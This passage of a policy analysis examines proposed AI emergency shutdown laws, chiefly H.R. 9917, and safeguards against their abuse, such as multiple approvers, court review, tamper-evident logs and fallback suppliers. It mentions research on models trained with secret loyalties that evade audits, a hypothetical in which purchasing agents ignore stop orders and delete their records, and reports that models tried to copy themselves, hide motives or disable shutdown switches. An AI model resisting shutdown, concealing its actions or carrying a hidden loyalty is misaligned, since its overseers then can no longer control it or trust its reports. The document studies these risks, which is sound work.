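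The Pentagon did follow another of Forethought's recommendations, by buying from several suppliers. An official told Vincent that the aim was to avoid dependence on a single vendor. This gives some protection against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but none against an official with authority over all the models. There are also early signs of AI making up for lost staff, although helping an overstretched office with its paperwork is very different from replacing a battalion. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, told a conference in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme and that GenAI.mil had arrived at the same time.

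Recent research has concentrated on secret loyalties in AI models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that auditors miss if all the auditors can do is question the model. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes experiments to test how well existing defences work.

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every American body now able to test these models for the government belongs to the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign state, but less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president. The foundation wants Congress to create its own evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which already answers to Congress. The evaluator would need more access than an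 ordinary customer has. In one experiment the foundation cites, auditors needed a model's weights and training data to find a goal that researchers had planted in it.

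## Emergency shutdown laws and safeguards against their abuse

If auditors found a hidden loyalty in a model that ministries and the public were using, a government would want to shut the model down within hours. A law that allowed this would also let a faction in office cut off a service its opponents relied on. Measures that make such abuse harder, such as running the service through several independent hosts, would also hinder a lawful government's shutdown.

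Requiring several hosts to obey can hinder an abusive order more than a legitimate one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government orders the shutdown of a dangerous model, and each host independently obeys promptly with probability 0.9. With one host, the order works 90% of the time. With three hosts, all must obey, so it works 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Now suppose a faction sends an order that looks suspicious, and each host obeys with probability 0.5. The faction succeeds half the time against one host, but only 0.5³ = 13% of the time against three. Going from one host to three lowers the government's chance of success by about a fifth and the faction's by three-quarters.

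The difference comes entirely from the hosts' ability to recognise a bad order. If they obeyed good and bad orders equally often, the extra hosts would hinder both equally. A shutdown law can therefore reduce the conflict by making lawful orders easy to recognise and protecting hosts that refuse unlawful ones.

### The main proposals

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their own models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, the department would get no direct access to the companies' servers, so officials would have no credentials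 to run the services themselves.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a bill that would leave the shutdown decision to the companies. The European Union can already restrict or withdraw models under its AI Act.

| | H.R. 9917 | Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident such as resistance to shutdown, loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage | An AI system becomes uncontrollable | A breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or serious concern about a systemic risk |
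| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The company | The European Commission |
| Who carries it out | The company | The company | The company |
| Milder steps | Yes, and the response must be proportionate | The company's choice | Yes, including measures to reduce the risk |
| Review | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | No government order to appeal | The EU's courts |
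| Duration | No fixed limit | The company's choice | No fixed limit |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | — | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, discuss remedies with the developer and make the developer's promises binding before it restricts anything. This process suits a danger that develops over months better than one that develops overnight. A company with $10 billion in turnover would risk a single EU fine of up to $300 million, which H.R. 9917's daily penalty would reach after 15 days of noncompliance.

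Neither American bill is law. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

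H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the newly elected Congress meets in January. After that, he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the incoming Democratic majorities as at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Those majorities could pass a bill but would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists kill switches among the ideas with emerging bipartisan support but describes the scope and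 timing of any law as uncertain.

Two bills in committee, H.R. 10538 and its Senate counterpart, S. 5493, would go further and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would leave existing services running, but unless the rules made an exception, it could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault.

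In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced by the government in November 2025, would regulate large data centres and let a minister direct their operators to act against threats to national security. Such a direction would be less targeted than an order to a developer.

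### From incident to appeal under H.R. 9917

Suppose a company's model runs agents that order stock for supermarkets. Engineers tell the agents to stop, but some keep ordering and delete the records that would show it.

Nobody has died, but H.R. 9917 still requires a report if an AI system concealed its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursued a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. The company has 15 days to report the incident, so officials can respond quickly only if the company calls sooner or they find out another way. In this case, the company calls at noon.

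The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of her department. She consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and at 6 p.m. orders the company to suspend the purchasing agents but leave the rest of the service running. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, tell affected users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks that it has, inspecting the site if necessary.

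If the company thinks the order is too broad, it has until 6 p.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. She has five days to answer, and if she doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. That court has generally refused to hear a challenge while the challenger's own request for reconsideration is pending, so the company may have to choose between a quick appeal to the Secretary and a quick appeal to the court. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

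The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and this test raises two problems. The first is whether the figure applies to each model or to all of a company's large models together. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* takes it to mean revenue from one model, but that would exempt all new models, since they would have earned nothing the year before. The bill makes sense only if the figure is a combined total. The Secretary has to update the definitions by rule and could settle the matter. The second problem is that a cloud company running its own copies of the purchasing model would need a separate order, and would be covered only if it passed the revenue test itself.

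### An official acting in bad faith

The Secretary could use H.R. 9917 to cut off the opposition's campaign staff from AI services five days before an election. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as risking a breach of the law or of the service's terms, and her emergency orders could require them to do so.

She would first need a covered incident. Two of the triggers require the AI system to act in a way that looks deliberate, but they set no minimum level of harm. A large service probably produces something every week that an official could describe as concealment or an unintended goal. A third trigger, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, does not specify that the AI must be the one interfering. If a company's staff resisted an earlier order, she might argue that this justified an emergency order.

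The president appoints both of the officials she consults, and they could object but could not stop her. Her order must be proportionate, which gives the company a good legal argument but no immediate protection.

The company could refuse to comply, but five days of refusal would risk a penalty of up to $100 million, while the smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology. However, the department can impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing. To force compliance sooner, it would have to ask the Attorney General to sue, which would put the evidence before a judge. Refusing may therefore be the fastest way to get a court to look at the order, but also the riskiest.

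If the company obeyed, the campaign staff would soon know, because the company must notify affected users. They could go to the press at once. A request for reconsideration would probably achieve nothing before polling day, since the Secretary could leave it unanswered. The appeals court could suspend the order while it considered the case, but the bill does not require the court to act quickly. Only the company can appeal under the bill, so the campaign would need another legal basis to sue. Congress would receive a report, but there is no deadline for it, and public-records law would not give access to the confidential information that the company gave the department.

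Most of the protection thus comes from the company's willingness to refuse and from publicity, which was the main restraint in June 2026. An official who wanted to avoid even the limits in H.R. 9917 could send another export-control letter, which requires no incident and no notice to users, because the bill leaves that power unchanged. The bill's safeguards would restrain a faction only if Congress also made it the only legal way to shut down an American AI service in an emergency.

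### Arguments over the bills

Lieu mainly argues that AI systems have begun to act as well as answer questions, so people need a reliable way to stop them. He also wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that he cited the White House's recent restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The second argument is the better one for a statute, because officials already switch models off using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A written procedure with an appeal would be an improvement if it replaced those laws.

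The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, partly with an unreleased model. The department could argue that the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents left it. A company facing a $20 million daily penalty would contest that reading. Lieu and Moran could avoid the dispute by extending the bill to any test that harms outsiders.

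Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a more basic problem, that a model may copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch, and reports that models have been caught trying all three. Such behaviour is grounds for an order under H.R. 9917, but the order goes to a company that may already have lost control of the model. The bill would still help with less capable systems and with operators who hesitate for commercial reasons. It does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so a switch could fail the first time anyone used it.

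Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the bill to create a false sense of security. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that companies would only meet the government's minimum instead of competing on safety. He also thinks officials are far more likely to misuse the power, or cause new problems with it, than to stop a cyberattack in time. Nobody can test that prediction yet. The June order shows that misuse is possible without this bill, but a dedicated shutdown power would be easier to use and to defend in court.

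Reason argues that safety rules can also drive an industry away, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. Ted Lieu replies that his bill does not slow companies down as they build their models, and in an article his office reposted, he compares it to crash testing for cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* likewise describes the shutdown power as a foot ready at the brake. The crash-test comparison fits the duty to build a working switch but not the power to use it, because no car safety regulator can remotely stop every car of one make during an election.

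Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, arguing that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". H.R. 9917's thresholds of $100 million in computing power and $500 million in revenue would exempt nearly all such products. But the bill also covers companies that sell products built on someone else's large model, so a very successful medical program could be covered. A hospital might then lose the program because of an incident unrelated to medicine, though the bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

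Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power, but it does little to restrain the people best placed to seize a service. A chief executive who had joined a faction could refuse to shut a service down, or use the shutdown against a rival. Companies can already switch off the models they host, so his bill would mainly ensure that they kept that ability as their systems became more autonomous.

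### Approval by several people

Requiring more than one approver prevents an official from ordering a shutdown alone. It also delays the shutdown until the other approvers respond, which may take an hour if they are on call. The number of approvals required matters as much as the number of people who can give them.

Suppose each approver has a 0.2 chance of siding with a faction and a 0.1 chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

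| Who must approve | Chance that a faction's order goes out | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 10% |
| All three officials | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 3% |

Requiring all three officials to agree almost eliminates misuse but makes the emergency power unreliable. Requiring any two is less open to misuse and more reliable than relying on a single official, because two honest officials can outvote a dishonest one and the third can replace someone who is missing. This is one of the few ways to reduce misuse without weakening the legitimate power.

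The figures assume that the three decide independently. If one president appoints them all and can dismiss them, they may all join the same faction, and the chance of misuse would rise back towards 20%. H.R. 9917 names three senior officials but requires only one to agree, and all three serve the same president. A judge, an official with a fixed term and a senior member of the opposition would be more independent. Giving a legislator a vote on executive orders would raise constitutional problems in the United States, but the legislator could receive immediate notice instead.

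### Courts, deadlines and reasons

Court review is the strongest defence against an order with a false pretext, but a hearing could take days, which is too long in an emergency. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General may authorise surveillance without a warrant in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could similarly let officials act first, then require them to persuade a judge within, say, 72 hours that the order was justified. The review would not delay the shutdown, and the government rather than the company would have to go to court.

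The rule would not stop a faction that needed the service off for only a day. A judge can also be misled, as happened in the DOGE case. Letting the company and affected customers give evidence would help prevent this, because they know how the service was behaving.

An order that expires automatically stops a short emergency from becoming permanent control. It adds no delay at the start, but it can put a dangerous model back in service if officials miss the renewal deadline. Who may renew the order is crucial. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. A seven-day limit that only a court could extend would be much stricter, and it would have forced the Commerce Department to defend its June order in court before lifting it.

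Publishing the reasons for an order makes it harder to use a safety power for an unrelated purpose. Officials could publish the legal basis, the scope, the time and the name of the person responsible within an hour or two. They might have to withhold technical evidence, since describing a jailbreak could teach people to use it, but a judge and the relevant congressional committees could review the evidence in private. Publication is slow to restrain a faction that does not mind criticism, but it more immediately helps staff at other companies, who can compare the order with the law before they receive one of their own.

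### Records and whistleblowers

A tamper-evident record can later expose covert changes, such as altered instructions or an administrator account given to a faction. The system gives every entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If anyone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those of the entries that follow. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating them all, so an outside body such as a court needs to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

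Such a record adds almost no delay and would prevent an official from backdating an order or inventing a reason afterwards. It would have shown from the start that the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic came after the decision. But the record proves only what someone entered and when, not whether the stated reason was true, and an insider who can bypass it leaves no entry to check.

An engineer may notice that a model answers questions about one politician differently, or that an order came by telephone without a written record. Legal protection for whistleblowers is therefore the main safeguard against covert alteration and secret compelled use. It does not slow a lawful shutdown, but a disclosure may take weeks to have any effect, and an employee could expose real security secrets. The law can reduce the risk of exposure by protecting disclosures to a court, an inspector general or a congressional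 committee.

Existing whistleblower protections do not fit these abuses well. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which it defines mainly by mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Quietly adjusting a chatbot to favour a candidate would not clearly qualify. In Congress, the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast. To protect against a faction, such a law would have to cover government contractors, and it would have to apply to political misuse of a service as well as accidents.

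### Separate suppliers and tested fallbacks

Using several suppliers protects customers if one company is captured or its leaders cut them off. But officials with a good reason to stop a model everywhere must then reach every host, which could add hours. They can shorten that delay by keeping a current list of hosts and agreeing in advance how each will confirm an order. The list would also help a faction, so each host should still check every order separately.

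A fallback takes over the most important work when the main AI service stops. It could be another company's model, an open-weight model on the customer's own machines or a procedure that staff can follow without AI. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. If the fallback works, a justified shutdown does less harm, so officials can order it sooner, and a faction gains much less leverage by threatening to cut the service off. Unlike extra hosts for the same model, a fallback does not make the dangerous model harder to stop.

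A fallback service works only if customers have practised switching to it. Many of Cloudflare's customers could not switch during its 2025 outage, and the Pentagon missed its own deadline for replacing Claude. An earlier version of the same model is a convenient fallback when a fault is new to the latest version, but a poor one when the model has a hidden loyalty, because both versions may share it. TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider shutdowns in their supplier contracts now, without waiting for a law. A useful contract would require the supplier to give notice and provide a copy of the customer's data. Customers could practise by switching off the main service on an ordinary working day to see what breaks.

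### Europe's dependence on American services

Even a well-designed American shutdown law would give the US government power over services that people in other countries use. H.R. 9917 has no geographical limit and does not require the Secretary to consult the State Department or warn allies. Politico notes a Reuters report, published the day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, which will be harder if Congress passes a law with that name.

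The European Commission's main response is a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. When it announced the plan in April 2025, the Commission aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to have highly critical uses run on secure clouds based in the EU. More capacity would give customers an alternative after a cut-off, but not if an American company still controlled the software.

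"Sovereign" clouds are meant to close this gap. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, with separate systems and staff who live in the EU, and says those staff could keep it running without contact with the rest of the world. Amazon still owns it, so its managers might have to choose between an American order and European law. France's stricter SecNumCloud certificate limits companies from outside the EU to 24% of a provider's shares individually and 39% together, which makes it harder for a foreign parent to give the provider orders. French customers can still buy American technology if a French-controlled company runs it under licence.

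Even a European-owned cloud would need American-designed chips and, for the most capable closed models, an American developer. If the cloud already had a working copy of a model's weights, it could keep answering requests after a cut-off but would receive no new versions. An open-weight model would avoid the developer's licence checks and new export orders, but it would probably be somewhat less capable, and the cloud would still need spare chips. Europe could therefore protect its basic services fairly soon, but full independence would be expensive and take many years.

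Switching to a national AI supplier also moves a control point to the home government rather than removing it. A French or Hungarian government that could not switch off a foreign service might be able to switch off a national one with a phone call. European public bodies worried about abuse by a domestic faction may be safer with two suppliers under different governments than with one under their own. A rule reserving all government work for national suppliers would prevent that arrangement.

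Chavez proposes that Washington accept binding limits on cutting off its allies. The grace periods it gave Kaspersky's and Huawei's customers were discretionary, so nobody can count on one next time. A statute could require the government to try milder steps first, give advance warning and allow time to move data, with an exception for immediate danger. American companies would also benefit, because customers who trust the supply have less reason to leave.

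A president might object that a threat works better when the other side cannot predict its limits, and that a required warning gives a hostile user time to copy data or finish an attack. The exception for immediate danger addresses the second objection but creates a loophole, since the official who wants the cut-off would also decide whether the danger is immediate. Allies may also doubt the promise because Congress can repeal any limit it enacts. A right for foreign customers to challenge a cut-off in an American court would make the limit more credible, but it would depend on the same slow courts. A careful European government would therefore welcome such a law but keep its fallback.
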